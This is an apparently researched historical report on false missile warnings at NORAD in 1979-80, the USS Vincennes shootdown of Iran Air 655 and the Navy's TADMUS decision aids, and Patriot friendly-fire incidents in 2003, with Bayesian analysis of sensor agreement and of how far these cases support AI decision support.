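### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

NORAD was testing new software on 427M, the same computer system that handled real warnings. Its officials had seen the risk and asked for a separate test computer, but were refused for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). On 9 November, data from a simulated mass attack passed into the live display, and the system, as designed, automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

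Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The staff in Cheyenne Mountain could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds, however, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that NORAD's display did not match the data they were receiving directly from the sensors. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none, and the warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches.

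Brown wrote that the conference identified the alarm as false in less than six minutes. According to *November 9, 1979*, a short historical note, NORAD assessed that no attack was under way eight minutes after the test data appeared. By then, ten fighters had taken off to intercept Soviet aircraft. The airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war had also left Andrews Air Force Base, without the president or the defence secretary.

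Accounts differ on whether the alert reached nuclear forces. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, but he had an interest in reassuring people. Official accounts from those weeks were not always accurate. The State Department told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but the political scientist Scott Sagan later found that no such alert had occurred.

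In a March 1980 letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, reported that four months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault behind the 1979 false alarm. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Many retellings nonetheless blame a technician who loaded the wrong tape.

### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

NORAD checked its lines to the other posts by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a 46-cent chip failed in the minicomputer that prepared the messages and began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. The data for NORAD's own screen took another route, so NORAD could not see the errors in the messages it was sending.

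The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes the sequence of events. The first sign of trouble, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. The longest alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
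| Less than 2 | SAC orders its crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 long-range missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| Soon after 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 long-range missiles, all of which have supposedly already landed. The duty officer moves to a threat assessment conference, and NORAD reports that there is no attack |
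| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer convened the higher conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that type of conference also set off protective steps. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

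In interviews, Air Force staff gave the senators three reasons why every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong: the sensors had detected nothing, the counts did not develop as they would in an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The last two resulted from the way this particular chip failed. If it had sent the same plausible count to every post, the lack of sensor detections would have been the only sign of an error.

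The alarm recurred on 6 June while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the fault. Engineers had added a program to catch a repeat, but it did not stop the false data. SAC's crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

Sources disagree about the date of one well-known story from this period. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then raised the number to 2,200. Odom called again to cancel the alarm one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the story to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The time of the call is consistent with the June alarm, but Gates wrote that someone had loaded exercise tapes, which is consistent with the November one.

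### How much agreement between two sensors proves

Officers had good reason to look for a second source. The illustrative figures used for Petrov's alarm assume a prior probability of attack of 1 in 100,000, a 95 percent chance of detecting an attack, and a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. With those figures, Bayes' rule gives about a 0.9 percent chance of attack after one sensor's alarm.

Now suppose that a second sensor has the same error rates and that its errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely. Both detect 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, of attacks. Both raise a false alarm on the same day only 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or 1 day in a million. The chance of an attack when both sound the alarm is therefore:

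(0.9025 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.9025 × 0.00001 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.90

That calculation assumes that the two produce false alarms independently. Suppose instead that they share a computer, and that a fault in it makes both report a nonexistent attack on 1 day in 10,000. This shared fault is a hundred times as frequent as the chance coincidence, and it lowers the figure to about 8 percent. The table shows the results over ten million days, including 100 with an attack.

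| Evidence | True alarms | False alarms | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, nothing known about a second | 95 | About 10,000 | About 0.9% |
| Two independent sensors agree | About 90 | About 10 | About 90% |
| Two sensors agree but can share a fault | About 90 | About 1,010 | About 8% |
| One sensor sounds the alarm and an independent one stays silent | About 5 | About 9,990 | About 0.05% |

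Adding sensors does not solve the problem if the same fault can affect them all. However many perfect sensors there were, the chance of attack after a unanimous alarm could not exceed about 9 percent, because the fault would still produce ten false alarms for every real attack. Dual phenomenology protects against sunlight and geese, which fool one kind of sensor at a time, but not against a fault in a computer that receives data from both kinds.

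A rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too low. NORAD's representatives told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or communications fault sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records before June 1980. If one in 70 of these errors looked like two sensors agreeing, common faults would be as frequent as the example assumes.

The bottom row of the table describes what reassured the officers in these incidents. If a working sensor detects no missiles when they should already be within its view, that is strong evidence against an attack. In Petrov's first five minutes, any missiles would not yet have been within view of the Soviet radars.

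### What changes when a program merges the data first

An AI system that fuses sensor data could do this arithmetic faster and more consistently than a tired officer. It could always give the proper weight to a radar that detects nothing, and it could learn from past records how often two sensors err at the same time. A simple rule would have been enough to reject the 220 missiles that had supposedly landed before any sensor detected them.

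A fusion program can only assess the data it receives. In November 1979, a simulated attack entered the system upstream of the display. A fusion program at that point might have found the various reports in close agreement and reported an attack with high confidence. Training adds to the danger because no country has ever suffered a mass nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the program on simulated ones. An exercise scenario might then match the patterns it learned better than a real attack would.

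An error in the program's software could also mislead every command post at once, as the test data briefly did in 1979, if all the sensor data pass through the program first. Telephoning another post would not help much, because the officer there would be reading the same estimate.

A single fused estimate also does not show why it is low or high. A 1 percent chance of attack could mean that one satellite has reported a launch and the missile would not yet be within radar range. It could also mean that two sensors agree but the program rates a fault in their shared computer as a likely cause. An officer should wait for the radars in the first case and call the technicians in the second, but cannot tell from the number alone which case applies.

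Designers can reply that they can show each sensor's original data next to the fused estimate. The American system already did something similar. Satellites and the newer coastal radars sent their data directly to all four command posts, so the three outside NORAD could compare NORAD's analysis with their own. This is the main reason the false alarms ended quickly, and it is the best argument for showing the original data.

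Operators can check a warning against raw sensor data only if they receive that data. Data from the older Arctic radars went only to NORAD, so when SAC's screen showed 2,020 long-range missiles supposedly detected by those radars, SAC could not check the radars' own output. The raw display must also be separate from the fusion program, because a fault in a program that produces both displays can corrupt both.

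Officers also need time to check a warning against other data, and orders to do so. On 3 June SAC had direct data from the satellites, but its duty officer had orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. SAC later changed the procedure so that, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting the bombers.

Separate systems can also disagree when neither has failed. GAO testified in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts did not process data identically. An officer who sees two different counts has to work out whether a fault or a difference in method caused the discrepancy. Giving every post identical software would remove this confusion, but every post would then have the same bugs.

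### Repairs and responsibility

NORAD got its separate test centre after the November alarm, at a cost of $16 million according to GAO. Meanwhile, tests continued to cause problems. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on 5 March 1980 a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. The next day an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly and sent out test data as real. A general was monitoring each test, and staff recognised both errors before any forces reacted.

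After the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD stopped formatting its line checks as attack warnings. It added programs to check each outgoing message against its source data, and a screen that showed its staff what the other posts were receiving. The posts also kept a voice line permanently open. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, records a new rule that SAC should wait for a NORAD confidence rating or direct sensor data before moving its forces.

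Senators Hart and Goldwater traced the June alarms to the chip, while GAO blamed faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages. GAO also criticised the management of the computer project, which had involved eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use standard military computers that could not meet its needs. On this view, responsibility lay with a series of decisions about money, equipment and management. Neither GAO nor the senators named an individual as responsible for the alarms.

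Some officials did not want a wider inquiry. When one of Carter's advisers proposed a White House study of accidental nuclear war, Odom (1980) objected in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* that it could lead to "debates we cannot win" about weaknesses in the command system.

### Why scholars were less reassured than officials

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data at every step. GAO was more worried and wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Brown's tone depended on his audience. On 7 June he told Carter the situation was "very serious" and that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. Within a week, in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), he suggested that officials tell the public there was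 "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan treats the alarms as "normal accidents", meaning failures that complex and tightly connected systems will eventually produce, however careful their operators are. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he objects that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the faults were signs of deeper design problems, and that they treated each alarm that ended safely as proof that the system was safe. Sagan also argues that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

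In the illustrative figures, two agreeing sensors that can share a fault indicate an 8 percent chance of attack when the prior chance is 1 in 100,000. If fear of war during a crisis raises the prior chance to 1 in 1,000, the same agreement indicates a chance of about 90 percent. Even an officer who reasoned perfectly would then mistake a shared fault for a probable attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that tension was low in November 1979, which made officers sceptical from the start.

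The safeguards worked every time, but they were tested in only four threat assessment conferences, too few to show how reliable they were. Officers who misjudged one serious alarm in five would still have about a 41 percent chance of getting four in a row right. The hundred or more lesser evaluations are a longer record, but many were probably easy.

False reports continued after the repairs. In September 1985 GAO told Congress that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the earlier false reports but that false reports "have not stopped". In February of that year, an Air Force officer had written in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) that NORAD's computers had performed flawlessly since a thorough test in November 1980.

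The senators and Brown also worried that crews might mishandle a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion at the command posts even after everyone had agreed that the June data were wrong, and they asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a genuine one. The incidents provide no evidence on either concern, because none involved a real attack.

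## The USS Vincennes in 1988 and the decision aids built in response

Officers had corrected the computers' errors in the North American false alarms, but on 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes misread measurements that were correct. The Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, was tracking an aircraft that had just taken off from Iran. The ship's computers recorded it climbing, as an airliner would, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain fired two missiles, which destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy responded with a research programme that tested new displays on experienced officers.

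### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the cruiser's system of radars, computers and displays for tracking aircraft and controlling missiles. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments that differ on important points.

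The USS Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats at 06:43 GMT, after one group of boats fired on its helicopter. The ship was still fighting four minutes later, when the airliner, Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and the Iranian air force. The flight was 27 minutes behind schedule, and its course took it towards the ship. The crew knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. They also knew that in May 1987 the captain of another American warship, the USS Stark, had judged an approaching Iraqi aircraft harmless before it attacked.

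Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible air threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. When a gun jammed, the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to bring another to bear, throwing books and equipment off desks in the command room.

| Time (GMT) | Altitude and distance on the tapes | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
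| 06:47 | 900 feet, 47 nautical miles | Radar operators detect the aircraft |
| 06:50 | About 6,200 feet, 34 nautical miles | An operator reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet, 29 nautical miles | Vincennes tells its headquarters it will fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet, 20 nautical miles | Rogers holds fire while operators keep sending radio warnings |
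| 06:53 | 11,230 feet, 16 nautical miles | Shortly afterwards, a crew member begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12,400 feet, 12 nautical miles | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet, 8 nautical miles | The missiles hit |

Rogers had waited partly because the ship had picked up no radar signals from the aircraft, but eventually he thought he could wait no longer. Iranian fighters could carry missiles with a range of up to 13 nautical miles, and the ship's own defences became less effective within 10. Nobody on the aircraft had answered the warnings. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

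### How a climbing airliner became a descending attacker

The mistake began with a transponder, an aircraft radio that answers electronic queries with a code. Civil and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft answer in Mode II. Flight 655 sent the Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight. But about three minutes after take-off, the identification operator saw the Mode II code 1100 on a separate readout. Intelligence reports had linked that code to Iranian F-14s, so he announced on the ship's internal voice circuit that the aircraft might be an F-14.

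The signal was probably real but came from another aircraft, and its code appeared only once. The readout showed only replies from within a set band of distance, and the operator had to move that band by hand. He had selected the airliner as it took off, then left the band over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew out of it. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far across the water, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered.

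The altitude error came much later. Fogarty found that Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, roughly 20 seconds before he turned the key. Then the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the rest of the team, began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Three colleagues later supported him, but Crowe doubted that they had reached the same conclusion independently. They could all hear the same voice circuit, so one person's error could mislead the others.

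Some of the crew's memories must have formed after the event. One controller recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet and a range of six nautical miles. According to the tapes, it was not at that altitude until 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreckage was falling.

A change of track number may have added to the confusion. Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, which another American ship was using for the same plane. A British ship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away. An operator on Vincennes called up that track for five seconds, when the friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 to 450 knots, but the tapes showed about 385. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between the ships, but a person could still have confused the two numbers.

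Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony. They applied the term "scenario fulfilment", which means interpreting new data to fit a story one already believes. The coordinator was certain that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, and an attacking fighter might well descend. He also considered the officer in charge of air defence weak and inexperienced, so he began announcing updates himself whenever the circuit was quiet, and was eventually shouting. The captain's main adviser on the air threat testified that he "had no reason to doubt" the reports, and he passed them on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him.

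This diagnosis was made after the event, and Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation. The coordinator might have swapped the figures for altitude and distance, or called out falling distances that listeners took for altitudes. Both explanations could be true, since people are less likely to notice a slip that confirms what they expect.

People in the same room had plenty of contrary evidence. Between 06:49 and 06:52, the operators sending the radio warnings read out altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet. One officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers acknowledged him. A sailor had looked for the flight in the published schedule but did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, the flight's late departure and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai. An officer on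 the USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat to his ship, though unlike the Vincennes crew, he did not have to make that judgment during a gunfight.

### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

The tapes support the account in Time's *blaming men not machines*, which said that the sailors had misread radar data. They do not support the claim in some other accounts that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its answer, which would have been a case of algorithm aversion. Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and the radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one.

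| Information | What Aegis recorded or displayed | What people added |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | The correct figure, on individual consoles but not on the large screens | The report that the aircraft was descending |
| Transponder code | Mode III code 6760, attached to the airliner's track; a separate readout briefly showed Mode II code 1100, attached to no track | The belief that code 1100 came from the airliner |
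| Identity | No finding of its own about the type of aircraft | "Unknown assumed enemy", which standing orders required for every track from Iran; then the label "F-14", which an operator put on the large screen |

The large screens therefore displayed the crew's guess that the aircraft was an F-14. They did not display its climb, which Aegis had measured correctly and which made an attack less likely.

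Bayes' rule shows that the operator could not judge the value of a transponder signal without knowing which location the readout was set to. Airlines had scheduled departures from Bandar Abbas at six different times that day, and Iranian F-14s had flown one patrol a day since 25 June. Leaving other aircraft aside, the odds were 6 to 1 that a departing aircraft was an airliner. Suppose the readout would show code 1100 for 90 percent of F-14s. If stray signals would make the code appear for only 1 airliner in 100, seeing it raises the chance of an F-14 to about 94 percent. If the readout is still set to an airfield with military aircraft on it, and would show the code for half of all airliners, the chance is only about 23 percent. These error rates are illustrative, and the gunfight was a good reason to start from odds less favourable to an airliner.

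The investigators disagreed about whether better information would have saved the airliner. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't decisive, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield, flying towards the ship during a battle and answering no warnings, would still have looked hostile. Crowe was defending officers whom the Pentagon cleared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, but his argument has merit. If he was right, a better display would have helped less than a different rule for unidentified aircraft. Crist ordered a correction to the rule that treated every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

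Some of the technical remedies were simple and did not require artificial intelligence. Fogarty recommended letting crews display altitude on the large screens and looking for a way to make the transponder readout follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending".

### How the Navy's researchers thought officers decide

The Navy also started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The Navy had in mind both the Stark, whose captain had dismissed a real threat, and the Vincennes, whose captain had fired on a false one. An aid that only made officers quicker or slower to shoot would have prevented one of these disasters while making the other more likely.

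*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains the theory behind the programme. Experienced officers in a crisis rarely list their options, score each one on several criteria and choose the best, as traditional decision theory has people do. Earlier researchers had studied 14 real incidents involving Aegis cruisers and found 183 decisions, of which 103 were about what was happening and 80 about what to do. The officers had compared several courses of action in only 5 percent of the decisions about what to do. Usually, their judgement of what they were facing determined their response.

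Officers made about 87 percent of their assessments by feature matching, recognising a situation because it resembled earlier ones. For example, an officer might recognise a low, fast aircraft with its fighter radar switched on as an attacker. Officers made the other 13 percent by story generation, building a causal explanation to connect incomplete or conflicting facts. Psychologists had earlier described jurors doing the same with trial evidence.

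The theory describes how experts think, and experts who think this way can still be wrong. On Vincennes, both matching features and building a story could have contributed to the error. The operator matched a single feature, the code 1100, to an F-14, and the resulting story of an attack then influenced how the team interpreted the altitude. The TADMUS researchers accepted that officers would keep thinking this way and tried to give them better information.

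Hutchins and colleagues first tested six pairs of officers on simulated versions of the existing displays. Each pair consisted of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, the captain's deputy for fighting the ship. Naval personnel working with the researchers played the rest of the team. Each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 aircraft or ships of interest in each. The researchers counted an average of 14 errors that could lead to deaths or serious political embarrassment, with a range from nine to 22. The officers took only about half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. Twice they fired on a Mirage fighter improperly, once without identifying it and once without warning it.

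Many of the errors resembled those made on the Vincennes. Officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later. The scenarios were deliberately overloaded, so they do not show how often such errors occur in normal operations. But the officers made these errors in a laboratory, without the danger of combat, which suggests that the Vincennes crew were not unusually careless.

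### Displays for the evidence on each side

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype aid that mostly rearranged data the ship already had. One panel plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, along with its past path and the reach of both sides' weapons. An officer could see a climb as a rising line instead of having to compare the current altitude with a remembered one. A revised version added an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, much as Crowe had suggested.

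The "basis for assessment" panel dealt most directly with scenario fulfilment. It listed the evidence for and against the current view of an aircraft, the missing information, and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept that view. On Vincennes, such a panel might have set the Mode II code and the unanswered warnings against the steady climb and the absence of radar signals. It might also have listed the assumption that the Mode II code came from this aircraft.

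A further panel, "comparison to norms", used coloured squares to show how closely an aircraft matched a template of known threats. Other panels ranked the contacts by priority, listed alerts and showed which actions were due. The designers wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers, but the aid also calculated a threat assessment and a priority for each contact. Officers who tried it asked to be able to override both.

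### What the experiment found

Morrison and his colleagues tested an early version of the aid with eight expert Navy teams in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the aid added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The scenarios simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many ambiguous aircraft and little time. Independent experts judged which contacts were critical and whether the teams had acted in time.

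| Measure | Result with the aid |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through a scenario | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late in a scenario | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings, and use of fire-control radar on threats | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
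| Share of conversation about critical contacts | Slightly higher, but not significantly |
| Pattern of who spoke to whom | No change |

The officers rated the aid's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7, and observers found them attending to it 66 percent of the time. With the aid, they asked colleagues for speeds and altitudes less often, but it made no difference to how often they asked where a contact was on the map. Morrison and colleagues had expected this because the aid was not linked to the map. This pattern makes it more likely that the improvement came from the information on the screen and not just from the novelty of a new tool.

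The results are stronger evidence about the Stark's problem, failing to act against a real threat, than about the Vincennes's, attacking a harmless aircraft. More defensive action against real threats means fewer misses, but none of the measures in the table counts how often a team engaged a harmless aircraft. The officers thought the "basis for assessment" panel would help them avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, but the experiment did not measure this, or whether the aid made officers quicker to abandon a mistaken first impression.

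The researchers could not separate the effects of the panels. Officers looked most often at the summary of an aircraft's data, its plotted path and the list of actions. They said the panel of evidence for and against was valuable when data conflicted and they had time to read it. On Vincennes the data conflicted, but Rogers had less than four minutes and was also fighting gunboats. A rising line on a graph would probably have helped him more than a list of arguments.

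Officers disliked the comparison with known threats and did not use it as the designers had intended, so the revised version left it out.

### Training, and whether the aids reached ships

The programme also worked on training. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced computer trainer that taught facts and procedures for air defence, when budget cuts and smaller crews were pushing the Navy to train more on board ship. In one experiment with tactical teams, training significantly affected performance, but the level of stress had no conclusive effect. That is a weak result for a programme concerned with stress, though researchers can impose only limited stress in a laboratory. Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to study training and the decision aid together in the programme's last phase (*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*).

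Published accounts of the aid describe a prototype on a personal computer, and none mentions the Navy installing it on a ship. It was still the subject of a usability study in September 1998 (Schmorrow, 1998, *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*). Parts of the design may have influenced later displays, but the experiments do not show how the aid would have performed at sea.

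### How far this supports AI decision support

TADMUS gives direct evidence that changing a display can improve what experienced officers notice and do under time pressure. This supports using AI to prepare the evidence for them. On Vincennes, for example, software could have searched the flight schedule, allowed for the time difference and the late departure, and listed Flight 655 as a possible match. It could also have flagged that the Mode II code did not belong to any track.

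The evidence is much weaker for an AI system that identifies an aircraft or missile, or says how it should be treated. On Vincennes, a confident label, "F-14", led people to stop looking at the data. That label came from a person, but an operator might well trust a computer's label as much or more. The eight-team experiment compared officers with and without the aid but did not test an aid that was deliberately wrong, so it cannot show whether officers would have caught its errors or followed them, which is the central question about automation bias. The designers also dropped the comparison with known threats, the panel closest to the output of a modern pattern classifier. Because the experiment had only eight teams and the panel was a crude display of coloured squares, this is a reason to test such outputs carefully but not to reject them.

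The theory behind TADMUS also depends on experience. Naval officers can recognise a threatening flight path because they have seen many aircraft. Missile warning crews see many test launches and regional attacks, so a display of track history might help them identify a missile. But nobody has experience of a nuclear attack on the United States, so an officer judging whether one has begun would have to compare the data with exercises or build a story to explain it. A panel listing contrary evidence would be most useful then, but the officer would have very little time to read it.

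## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: friendly aircraft classified as missiles

In Iraq in 2003, software misidentified friendly aircraft, whereas on the Vincennes people had misidentified an aircraft that the ship's computers measured correctly. American crews of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the software wrongly reported incoming missiles. Three airmen died. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft. Patriot crews relied on the same software when they engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war, none of which did any damage.

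### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where two soldiers sit at radar screens. In semi-automatic mode, the battery cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because they were planning for nuclear war. Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more crowded and classification errors are more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

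The Army's attitude to automation changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews had to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles. Intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many rapid steps for people to control each one, so crews switched the system to automatic mode. Hawley thinks the Army became complacent after that war. In 1992 he drafted a paper warning about misplaced trust in automated air defence, and after the 2003 war an Army investigator told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

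In 2003 the Patriot units' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They were not assigned to shoot at aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado and the silent transponder

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, instantly killing both men aboard. The Tornado had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when the battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the Patriot crew. The crew sent an electronic query to check whether it was friendly and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident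 to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry.

The error began with how the Patriot software classified tracks, which are a radar's repeated measurements of an object. The software compared each track's flight profile with stored criteria for different threats. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

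The software also treated the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal as a sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. A reply in the encrypted Mode 4 would have prevented the classification. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. A transponder without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either, and the board concluded only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

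A missing reply is weak evidence of a threat when most objects in the sky are friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war. If, for illustration, 1 in 100 had failed to answer, about 410 friendly flights would have been silent, compared with the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot crews engaged. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) rated electronic identification as having "low reliability".

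The crew had little contact with others who might have recognised the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board thought that the crew would have been more likely to identify the aircraft as friendly, even without an identification signal from it, if they had had a better picture of the airspace around them.

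Finally, the crew's training favoured firing. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It taught them to recognise generic threats, but not the specific threats from Iraq or the signs of a false alarm. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between classification and destruction. This longer interval may include the interceptor's flight.

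US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The soldiers followed the machine's wrong classification because the Army had trained them to trust it, whereas the term "automation bias" usually suggests a lapse by an individual who should have known better.

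### The F-16 that fired back

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board reports that American forces had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

It is unclear how the Patriot software classified the F-16, or how many seconds either side had to act. *Air Defense* (2003), on the military news website StrategyPage, reported that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the screens to stop a launch. The claim needs better evidence than this one brief report.

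Pilots were already wary of Patriot, a system the Army was telling its operators to trust. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes a study of the air war that described aircrews taking evasive action and calling radar planes to get a Patriot to break its lock. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns in his last e-mail home.

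### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. The software could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April White was flying back to his ship from a mission near Karbala. A Patriot battery reported a missile to its battalion's command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the track and concluded that a missile was heading for its position. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

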